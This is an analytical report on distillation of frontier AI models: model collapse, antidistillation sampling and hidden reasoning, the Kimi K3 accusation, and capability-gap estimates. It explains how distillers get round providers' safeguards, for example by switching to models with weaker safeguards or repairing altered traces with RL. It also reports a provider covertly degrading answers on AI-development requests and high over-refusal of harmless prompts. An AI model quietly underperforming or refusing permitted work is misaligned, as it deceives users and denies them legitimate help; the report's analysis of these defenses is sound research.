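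Even if only 5% of V3's corpus came from AI models, that would be 740 billion tokens, more than the upper end of Lambert's estimate for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns. DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3 was trained on pages containing AI-generated text, but said it had not deliberately added synthetic text to the pretraining data.

Most teacher text that ends up in pretraining data by accident probably doesn't help much. A product description written by ChatGPT, for example, contains little that a human-written one doesn't. The exceptions are pages where people have posted a teacher's solutions to hard problems, and the large collections of reasoning traces that researchers now publish. A filter for careful mathematics or working code can find these, so a developer may select AI-written text without meaning to. Blocking accounts does not prevent developers from getting teacher text this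 way. It is also hard to determine exactly how much distillation contributed to a model, since even the developer may not know which pages in its training data were written by AI.

### Model collapse

If AI text makes up more of each new corpus, models might get worse from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues described this danger in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original articles less and less well. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails.

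Rare material disappears first. Suppose 1% of texts concern some unusual subject and a developer samples 100 of them to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 covers that subject. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the subject and will never write about it, so common subjects take its place and later generations cannot recover it.

The experiment replaced most or all of the human text at every step, which no developer has reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, the decline was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. If each generation trains on all the earlier data as well, the error is instead proportional to

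1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models gave a similar result: the models got worse when new text replaced the old and did not when it accumulated.

Other theoretical work is less reassuring. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, even a small fixed share of lower-quality synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues found mixed evidence after one round of training on synthetic data. Models trained on mixtures with rewritten pages showed no decline at the scales studied, but models trained on mixtures with composed textbooks showed some of the patterns the theory predicts.

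Model collapse is fairly unlikely when a developer distills a frontier model, because the developer takes text from a model stronger than its own, checks much of it and mixes it with human writing. The *Nature* experiment, by contrast, trained weak models on their own unfiltered output. The risk is greater for a developer that pretrains mainly on composed text, because its student could lose subjects and styles that the teacher rarely uses. Developers can easily address this by adding back old web pages, which they already have.

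## What happens when access to the teacher is restricted

The owner of a frontier model can't take back the web pages, open-weight models and datasets that weaker developers already have, but it can limit what its API reveals. American companies hide raw reasoning, refuse requests on some subjects and keep some models off general sale. Researchers have also tried altering a model's text so that models trained on it learn less. All these measures also disadvantage honest customers, which limits how far a company can go while it competes for their business.

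### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much a student learns from the text that commercial models return. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's 3-billion-parameter open-weight model, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They describe the commercial models' outputs as summaries, whereas they could read the full traces of the small open-weight teacher in the last row.

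| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Text from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Text from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Full traces from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student | about 57% | 15.17% |

The second row is a fairer baseline than the first because the untrained student probably failed to give many answers in the expected form. Training on bare answers teaches a model to answer at once, which rarely works for a problem with several steps. The commercial text evidently contained enough of the steps for the student to learn to write them out. On MATH, training on this text added only 1 to 5 points over training on bare answers, perhaps because a model this small can imitate the form of a competition solution but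 cannot carry it out.

Allouah and colleagues varied how much of the teacher's reasoning the student could see. Summaries gave the student less information than full traces but still improved its performance, and bare answers were generally the least useful.

The comments that agents write between actions also reveal some of their reasoning. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses a smaller model to shorten these comments and also summarizes the hidden trace. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger, describes how Anthropic tested these protections by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. Anthropic found that the protections clearly reduced the gains in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. It called the protections "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

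These tests measured the student straight after fine-tuning, but a developer serious about catching up would then use RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) tested students before and after RL. In an experiment with an open-weight teacher, a student trained on material based on summaries and final answers initially did worse than one trained on full traces. After RL, the two scored almost the same on the harder mathematics tests. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

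This makes sense if the teacher's text mainly serves as a cold start. But the students had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics. Hiding the trace may hurt a follower more in long agent tasks, where successes are rarer and each attempt is expensive. Some companies also obtained hidden reasoning despite the restrictions.

A provider could stop returning summaries too, but customers use them to check how a model reached its answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), supports measures against distillation but counts this loss of visibility as one of their drawbacks. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a mathematical proof. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful to the researcher as well as for training.

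### Text altered to teach less

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed leaving the reasoning visible and changing how the teacher chooses its words. The method favors tokens that the teacher finds plausible but that would make poor training data. Allouah and colleagues express the general idea as

p_new(y) ∝ p_T(y) × exp(−λ v(y))

Here p_T(y) is the teacher's usual probability of writing text y, v(y) is how much a student would gain from training on it, and λ sets the strength of the defense. At λ = 0 the teacher's output is unchanged. As λ rises, the teacher avoids useful text more strongly and its output differs more from normal. The teacher's owner doesn't know which student a follower will train, so it estimates v(y) with a small stand-in model.

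Antidistillation sampling bases that estimate on how the text would change the stand-in's parameters, which takes a lot of computing. Allouah and colleagues devised a cheaper method called Product-of-Experts. It treats text as valuable when the teacher finds it much more likely than the stand-in does, and the formula then becomes a mixture of the two models:

p_new(y) ∝ p_T(y)^(1−γ) × p_S(y)^γ

where p_S(y) is the stand-in's probability. Take the earlier example, in which the teacher gives "vote", "meeting" and "decision" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the stand-in gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With γ at 0.65, a value used in the experiments, the new probabilities are 0.32, 0.46 and 0.22. A follower now sees "meeting" most often, but so does every other customer.

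Followers can respond by choosing what to learn from. Allouah and colleagues compared a student that weighted all the traces equally with one that gave more weight to the traces that helped it most. The table shows their results on GSM8K.

| Defense | Teacher's accuracy | Student that trains on everything equally | Student that adapts | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
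| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the student's score by 23 points, but the adapting student lost only 5, about as many as the teacher did. On MATH, both defenses cut the ordinary student's score from 15% to 9%, and adapting brought it back to about 13%. The adapting student sent no extra requests and did not rewrite any traces, so a better-equipped follower could probably recover more.

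*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) tested the same defense with different limits on the number of requests. At mild settings, a follower that could buy more text recovered most of what it had lost. Javaheri and colleagues found that RL also repaired much of the damage. They tested settings that lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After RL, students trained at the 10% and 30% settings almost matched the student of an unaltered teacher and did better than a model trained by RL alone. Only the 86% setting caused lasting harm, and customers would not use a model that inaccurate.

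Altering reasoning traces to prevent distillation can harm honest users in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. One altered trace in *The Distillation Game* repeats the word "raid" instead of solving a problem about airplane seats. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports cases where the final answer stays correct but the reasoning becomes incoherent or mixes languages. A customer who reads only the answer might not notice, but one who needs to check the reasoning can't use such a trace.

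Another approach is to let the teacher reason normally and rewrite the trace afterwards, which preserves the teacher's accuracy. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that this works against students with up to 32 billion parameters, but Allouah and colleagues note that nobody had tested it against a student that adapts. They also examined a rewriting method by Ma and colleagues that had reduced a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6%. That method had mostly removed the reasoning, shrinking the median trace in the published data from 240 words to 2.

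In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more limited use of altered text, in which companies "subtly alter responses" only for suspected distillers. This would spare most customers, but it depends on accurate detection. If 1% of 10,000 accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 90 distillers and 198 honest customers. Over two-thirds of the accounts receiving worse answers would then belong to honest customers, who would not know why. The agencies also say that Chinese companies already check the text they collect for such countermeasures.

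Anthropic had tried something similar a few months earlier. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that, according to the documentation for Anthropic's new models, they would limit their effectiveness on requests for "frontier LLM development" without telling the user. The restriction covered AI development in general, not just distillation. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and said users might see more false positives while the company refined the safeguard.

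### Refused subjects and withheld models

Openly refusing requests in one subject can prevent a competitor from distilling a model's skills in that subject. Anthropic reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and gave up because the model's safeguards interfered. Zhipu then turned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, specifically because it considered their safeguards weaker. The refusals protected Fable's skills, but Zhipu lost only the difference between Fable and the next best teacher. It would have lost more only if the other companies had refused as well.

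Javaheri and colleagues consider refusals sensible in a field like cybersecurity, where a provider already has reasons to restrict a model. But refusals can also interfere with legitimate work. The FORTRESS test pairs dangerous requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that resemble them. According to figures published by Thinking Machines, Fable 5 scored 96% on the dangerous requests but only 55% on the harmless ones, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98%. A company could hardly accept that many false alarms in ordinary programming or mathematics, the skills weaker developers want most.

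Withholding a model altogether seems more effective. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. It might have missed some, though a model with few approved users is easier to watch. Mowshowitz points to a security lapse in which contractors gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the risk of harm low, but Mowshowitz would worry most about distillation.

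Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same parameters but differ in which requests Anthropic blocks. Withholding Mythos 5 therefore mainly protects the capabilities that Anthropic blocks in Fable 5, and a weaker developer can still collect Fable 5's answers on other subjects. The US agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, which appears to be Zhipu's failed attempt.

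A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue from selling it. It may still use that model to train the ones it sells, and followers who distill from those would later get some of the benefit.

### Open-weight teachers

A follower that loses access to Claude can download another model to use as the teacher, read its logits and use on-policy distillation. In the first table, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model taught the student about as well as the three commercial models did, which shows that a follower doesn't need a commercial API to teach a small model basic mathematics. The tests in that table are easy by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about frontier skills.

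Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is a much larger example. The company says it began post-training with SFT on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reported. Western developers therefore learn from Chinese models too. The SFT used a small fraction of the compute, while most went to RL, with more than 30 million attempts, nearly six times as many as R1-Zero made.

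The table compares Inkling with Kimi K2.5, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5. Some scores come from the models' own developers, who may have tested them differently.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 29.7% | 29.4% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.2% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 77.6% | 76.8% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
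| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 43.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 68.3% |

Inkling matched Kimi K2.5 on the first three tests and beat it on the other two, so starting from a teacher's examples did not limit it to the teacher's level. This supports Lambert and Millidge's view of distillation as a head start. But Inkling remained well behind Fable 5, and Thinking Machines doesn't say how it would have done with Claude as the teacher, or with no teacher at all.

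An open-weight teacher may also pass on what it learned from a closed one. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on any of its exchanges with Claude, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly. Restricting an API can slow this, but once a student's weights are public, other developers can use it as a teacher without going through the original teacher's owner.

Open-weight teachers are most useful to developers that are further behind. A startup with a weak model could learn a lot from GLM-5.2, which almost matches Fable 5 on command-line tasks. Z.AI, which made GLM-5.2, has much less to gain from other open models. DeepSeek and Moonshot are in a similar position, since their own models are among the best open ones. If American companies closed their APIs completely, these three developers would lose the most, because only closed models are clearly stronger teachers than the models they already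 have.

### A developer's own models and existing data

Developers with restricted access to a teacher can use their own models as teachers. Javaheri and colleagues describe how DeepSeek went through three cycles of fine-tuning and RL, each time using the improved model to write better examples for the next. This needs no outside teacher, as DeepSeek had shown with R1-Zero. But for problems its model almost never solves, a developer would have to run many more attempts or pay human experts.

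It is hard to predict from current experiments how much a follower loses by relying on RL instead of distillation. When Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on the same set of mathematics questions, RL alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by RL did best. DeepSeek had earlier found that distillation beat RL by a wide margin for a 32-billion-parameter model. But DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from R1, while Javaheri and colleagues mainly used a 14-billion-parameter teacher. A follower probably loses more when the teacher is far ahead of it.

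Public datasets are another substitute for access to the teacher. In *tiny reasoning language model*, the developer Shekswess assembled about 78,000 reasoning traces for a model called trlm, three-quarters of them from OpenThoughts and an NVIDIA collection of R1 traces. Such data lets a newcomer skip the first round of collection, but it goes out of date. A company whose model has overtaken R1 will find few solutions in the data that its model could not write itself, whereas access to a current frontier model brings harder solutions with every release.

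Text that a follower collected from a frontier model remains useful after it loses access, so a ban today may have little effect on its next model and more on later ones. But a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5, which suggests that losing access can also slow development immediately.

### What US policy could restrict

In September, US agencies proposed that American companies alter their models' answers, look for suspicious patterns such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and share what they find with each other and with cloud providers. Sharing would address the weakness that Zhipu exploited by moving from one company's model to another's. It would also help with detection, because a single request for a proof or a program looks the same whether it comes from a distiller or a student. Javaheri and colleagues think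 defenses should analyze many requests together, but say that current defenses seem to find campaigns only after the fact.

Anthropic blocks requests that it confidently attributes to a distillation campaign, bans the accounts behind them and asks some suspicious users to verify their identity. These steps make large-scale collection harder. They are less effective against small collections, which can still be valuable to a strong base model, as the experiments with 1,000 examples show. They also don't cover text obtained outside the API. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors.

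The sanctions advocated in the Just Security article could penalize developers for distillation even when a provider fails to block their accounts. But the government would have to show who collected the text, and sanctions would not remove what a model had already learned.

Neither approach restricts access to open-weight models. The agencies' list of Moonshot's teachers includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. The United States could discourage its companies from publishing more weights, but China's developers would still have their own models and each other's. A ban on using Chinese models would be easier to enforce in the United States, but it would take away a teacher that Thinking Machines has just used.

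Lawmakers would also have to define distillation narrowly to avoid the harm to academics and small companies that Lambert warns of. A broad ban might do more damage to an American university that depends on text from stronger models than to a Chinese company that can generate its own.

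## How much of the capability gap distillation closes

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate that falls between the two views. The group tentatively concluded that distillation probably doesn't let developers with a tenth of the leading companies' computing power keep up with them. It may make the smaller developers' computing power go several times as far across a broad range of abilities, and much further on narrow benchmarks.

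### Epoch AI's estimate

A developer short of computing power can invent better methods, copy other companies' methods or train on their models' outputs. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps companies with more computing power. Epoch doubts that inventing methods does this, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power and some methods save more of it at larger scale. The biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

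Copying a method takes fewer resources than developing it. A team of academics came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. But the richer companies copy too, and a follower that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out a great deal for themselves.

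Epoch considers distillation the most promising of the three, though it gives no exact figure for the saving. If distillation cut the computing power a follower needs to a third, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to about 3.3-fold. If it cut the need to a fifth, the disadvantage would shrink to twofold. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of computing power, and on that scale the follower would close about 48% of the gap with the threefold saving and 70% with the fivefold saving.

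These percentages probably overstate the effect of distillation, because the tenfold figure covers whole computing budgets and distillation mainly saves on training. Suppose a follower spends a quarter of its budget on the final training run, and distillation makes that quarter five times as effective. Without a teacher, the same result would take twice the total budget (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2), so the fivefold gain in training only doubles the effective budget. Distillation could also reduce the need for experiments, but Epoch doesn't estimate by how much.

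### Evidence for a several-fold saving

Epoch first estimates how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's examples. The estimated saving is several-fold on GPQA and a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch distrusts the result because the two estimates differ so widely. The comparison also overstates the benefit of distillation, because pretraining is a very inefficient way to improve at competition mathematics and a developer without a teacher model would use RL instead. Epoch says in a note that these models learned from R1's token probabilities, but they learned only from its text.

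Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens is a broader measure. For models of the same size, it means about a sixfold saving in computation, but this is an upper bound on the saving from distillation because distillation was only one of many changes to the data.

OpenAI's "mini" models are the third case. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but they run so fast that Epoch thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch's capability index, described below, separates them more clearly. In the version Epoch published with its comparison of open and closed models, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 145.6. The gap is larger between GPT-5.4, at 156.1, and GPT-5.4 mini, at 148.7. OpenAI had its own models' logits and reasoning traces, so an outsider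 would probably do worse. A model with fewer parameters doesn't always take proportionally less computation to train, because developers often train small models on more text.

Epoch's estimate is therefore an informed guess. All three cases are more likely to overstate the saving than understate it, and none involves a student model near the frontier.

### The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index

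scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from the statistics of school tests and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope a describes how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% and one at 155 should score 73%. Epoch fits these numbers for all models and benchmarks together, so a model doesn't need a result on every benchmark. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

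The table compares leading models at five points in time. The first and last rows come from SCSP and the others from Epoch.

| Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 142 | DeepSeek-R1, about 139 | 3 |
| Late July 2025 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B (July version), 145.8 | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 7.7 |
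| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 |

The gap depends heavily on when it is measured. OpenAI's release of GPT-5, less than two weeks after the July 2025 Qwen model, widened the gap from 1.6 points to 4.2, although the best Chinese score had not changed. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes the scores of many American models.

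Epoch re-estimates every score when it adds results, so scores from different versions aren't exactly comparable. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in an earlier version. The re-estimation probably explains why scaling01 put Fable 5 at 160 and estimated K3 at 155.5 in July, while SCSP later gave them 163 and 158. The gap is about 5 points in both cases. All these scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are weak evidence of the gap today.

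Chinese models trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch reported an average delay of three months in 2025 and four months since January 2026. Epoch also found that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a developer that stays the same number of months behind now trails by more points.

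The choice of test matters even more. K3, released on July 16, 2026, ranges from level with the American models to more than half a year behind them.

| Test | K3's result | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's frontend coding ranking | first, ahead of Fable 5 | none |
| Artificial Analysis index | third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5 months |
| ECI (unofficial estimate) | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
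| FrontierMath | behind GPT-5.2 Pro | over 7 months |

The coding ranking is based on which web pages people prefer. The Decoder notes that K3 won that ranking but scored 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems on which some American models score close to 90%. scaling01 says agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and thinks the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

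Commentators therefore reached opposite conclusions about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) stressed the coding ranking. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report is titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". scaling01 concluded from the ECI that China had not caught up. Moonshot conceded that K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in an announcement quoted by Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

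### Other reasons for a gap to narrow

Readers can't tell how a developer achieved a capability score from the score alone. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, so it would probably have been better than earlier Chinese models even without a new teacher model. Followers also know which methods work because the leaders have shown it, and they can use RL to improve on the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks.

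The gap between released models also depends on what leading developers choose to release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161 and projected in July that Chinese models would probably reach that level between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. This projection implies a gap of about 11 months, twice the gap found by comparing K3 with older American models.

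Estimates of training computation do not cleanly isolate the effect of distillation. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores only 1.8 points lower. The accusers attribute this kind of saving to distillation. But Epoch also estimates that xAI used nearly 120 times as much computation for Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, and Grok 4 scores just one point higher. Since Grok 4 was also far less efficient than GPT-5, companies evidently differ a great deal in efficiency for reasons other than distillation. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

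scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration in Chinese progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, the fastest Chinese companies began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025. The US agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, however, and on the ECI the gap grew during the second half of 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider the method a good one and suggests that luck or the choice of companies might explain the acceleration.

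A convincing estimate would require training the same model with and without the teacher's text, and none of the accused companies has published such a comparison.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of building the model with outputs from Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers saw no evidence for the claim. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in their September advisory but gave no dates or amounts.

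Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. In Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia jokes that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. His timeline leaves out Fable's first launch. By scaling01's count, Fable 5 came out on June 9, 37 days before K3, and Willison (2026) was discussing its documentation the next day.

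| Date in 2026 | Event | Could outsiders use Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | yes |
| June 12 | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw it | no |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | yes |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases K3 | yes |

An October analysis in Lawfare gives the date of the withdrawal, which means Moonshot had at most about 18 days of access, three in June and 15 in July. A pretraining run of K3's size takes months, so Moonshot must have pretrained it before then, and Fable's text could have affected only post-training.

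Moonshot could feasibly have collected enough text. It sent Claude an average of about 250,000 requests a day that summer, mostly to other Claude models as far as anyone has reported. Three days at that rate would yield 750,000 exchanges, close to the roughly one million prompts in a typical supervised fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on a million examples of 5,000 tokens each would take 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips about two and a half days at a typical speed, even if K3 used all its parameters for every token, which it does not.

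SFT is only the start of post-training, which is why Lambert thinks K3 came too early for Fable to have influenced it much. To benefit fully from text collected in June, Moonshot would have had to restart post-training on a nearly finished model and complete it in under five weeks. It could more easily have added some Fable examples to a late round of fine-tuning, and text collected in July could hardly have been used for more than that.

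Anthropic has not publicly supported the government's claim. Its September report names Opus models, not Fable, as the target of Moonshot's distillation. Opus is a more plausible teacher for K3 because Moonshot had access to it for much longer. The agencies may also be referring to later updates to K3, as they apparently were with DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

K3's score also suggests that distillation from Fable did not make a large contribution. On the ECI, Moonshot's models rose from 145.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 to 151.6 with K2.6 in April 2026. At that rate, they would have reached about 154.8 by mid-July. scaling01 estimates K3's score at 155.5, which is less than a point higher and well within the margin of error. A large contribution from Fable should have produced a jump above the trend, especially in a much bigger model. Older Claude models may still have played an important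 role, since they could have supported the earlier progress as well.

### The delay in following a teacher

A developer that relies on a teacher model can't start distilling until that model is available. The table gives an illustrative schedule, in which only the first duration is based on a real model. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

| Step | Duration |
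|---|---|
| The owner tests its finished model before release | 1.5 months |
| The follower collects and selects answers | 0.5 month |
| The follower runs SFT and RL | 2 months |
| The follower tests and releases its model | 0.5 month |
| Total | 4.5 months |

During those months the teacher's owner keeps improving its own models. If g is the owner's progress in points per month, L the delay in months, and s the number of points by which the student surpasses its teacher, then

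gap at the student's release = g × L − s

The best American score on the ECI rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, a student that exactly matched its teacher after a delay of 4.5 months would trail the owner's newest internal model by about 5 points. Measured from the teacher's public release, the delay is 3 months and the gap is 3.3 points.

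The follower can repeat this cycle with every new teacher without getting any closer, so distillation can reduce a large gap to the length of the delay and then keep it there. That would fit the fairly steady delay of three to four months for open-weight models, although copying the leaders' methods would produce a similar pattern.

The delay can be short for a follower that already has a good base model and a working training process, because it can swap in a new teacher's answers, as MiniMax tried to do within a day. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5 and GLM-5.1 on April 7, so if Z.AI distilled its model from Claude, as some people allege, it needed only two months. The teacher's owner can lengthen the delay by holding back its best model, and it gains more from doing so when progress is fast.

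A developer that distills a rival's model can overtake the rival only if the student surpasses its teacher by more than the rival has improved in the meantime. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01's trend lines show China passing the United States in late 2027, but on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) the lines never cross. Anthropic, whose models Chinese companies distill heavily, had the steepest ECI trend of the companies compared.

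### How a student can surpass its teacher

Imitation alone brings a student closer to its teacher's level, but a developer can go further in several ways. The most important is RL, which rewards a student for solving a problem whether or not the teacher could solve it. RL is probably how Inkling beat Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers, on some tests.

Developers can also improve the training data by keeping only the teacher's correct solutions. A teacher that solves a problem in 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in 16 attempts 99.7% of the time, so the student can learn from correct solutions to problems the teacher usually gets wrong. This works only when someone can check the answers, and the benefit isn't guaranteed. The OpenThoughts experiments found little benefit from filtering.

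A developer can also combine teachers with different strengths. Suppose one teacher scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, while another scores 60 and 80. A student that scores 75 in both has a higher average than either teacher, though it beats neither in that teacher's best subject. The NSA, CISA and FBI say StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4. Anthropic says that for GLM-5.3, Zhipu had another American company's best model solve security problems and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions.

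The White House took a different view in a memorandum of April 23, 2026, saying that models built through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) disputes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, using results from a private cybersecurity test. In each of the test's ten scenarios, a model must find and exploit vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had already discovered, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities were not public, so a model could not have learned the answers from the web.

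GLM-5.1 did better on this test than Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly outperformed Opus 4.6, and so did a much smaller Qwen model in some scenarios. If the allegations are true, a student can surpass its teacher on problems that neither has seen, and the memorandum's claim does not hold in every case.

The result covers one field and only ten scenarios, and Claude's safeguards against hacking may have limited its performance. On the ECI, which covers far more ground, GLM-5.1 scores 149.9 and Opus 4.6 scores 155.3, as the memorandum would lead one to expect. Lebovic also reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1, so Z.AI had passed a teacher model but not the frontier. The example also counts only if Z.AI distilled Opus 4.6 before April, but the Zhipu exchanges for which Anthropic has published figures date from June and July.

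### Whether more distillation goes with better models

The public figures show no clear link between how much text these companies collected and how good their models are, though one might expect a link if distillation were the main source of their progress. MiniMax had by far the most exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, but it isn't among the four Chinese companies that scaling01 treats as leading. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot's K3 ranked above Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max on the Artificial Analysis index.

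Z.AI had the fewest exchanges of the four leading companies in the September disclosure. Its ECI score was rising by 16.2 points a year, compared with 13.8 for Moonshot. In April, before most of the counted exchanges took place, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI were within two points of one another.

This comparison is weak evidence against the accusers. Anthropic counted exchanges over different periods, other American companies have published little, and a company with poor data of its own may distill more because it needs to. Model size also matters, and K3 was by far the largest model. The comparison still suggests that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value, which makes sense if a small set of well-chosen examples gives much of the benefit.

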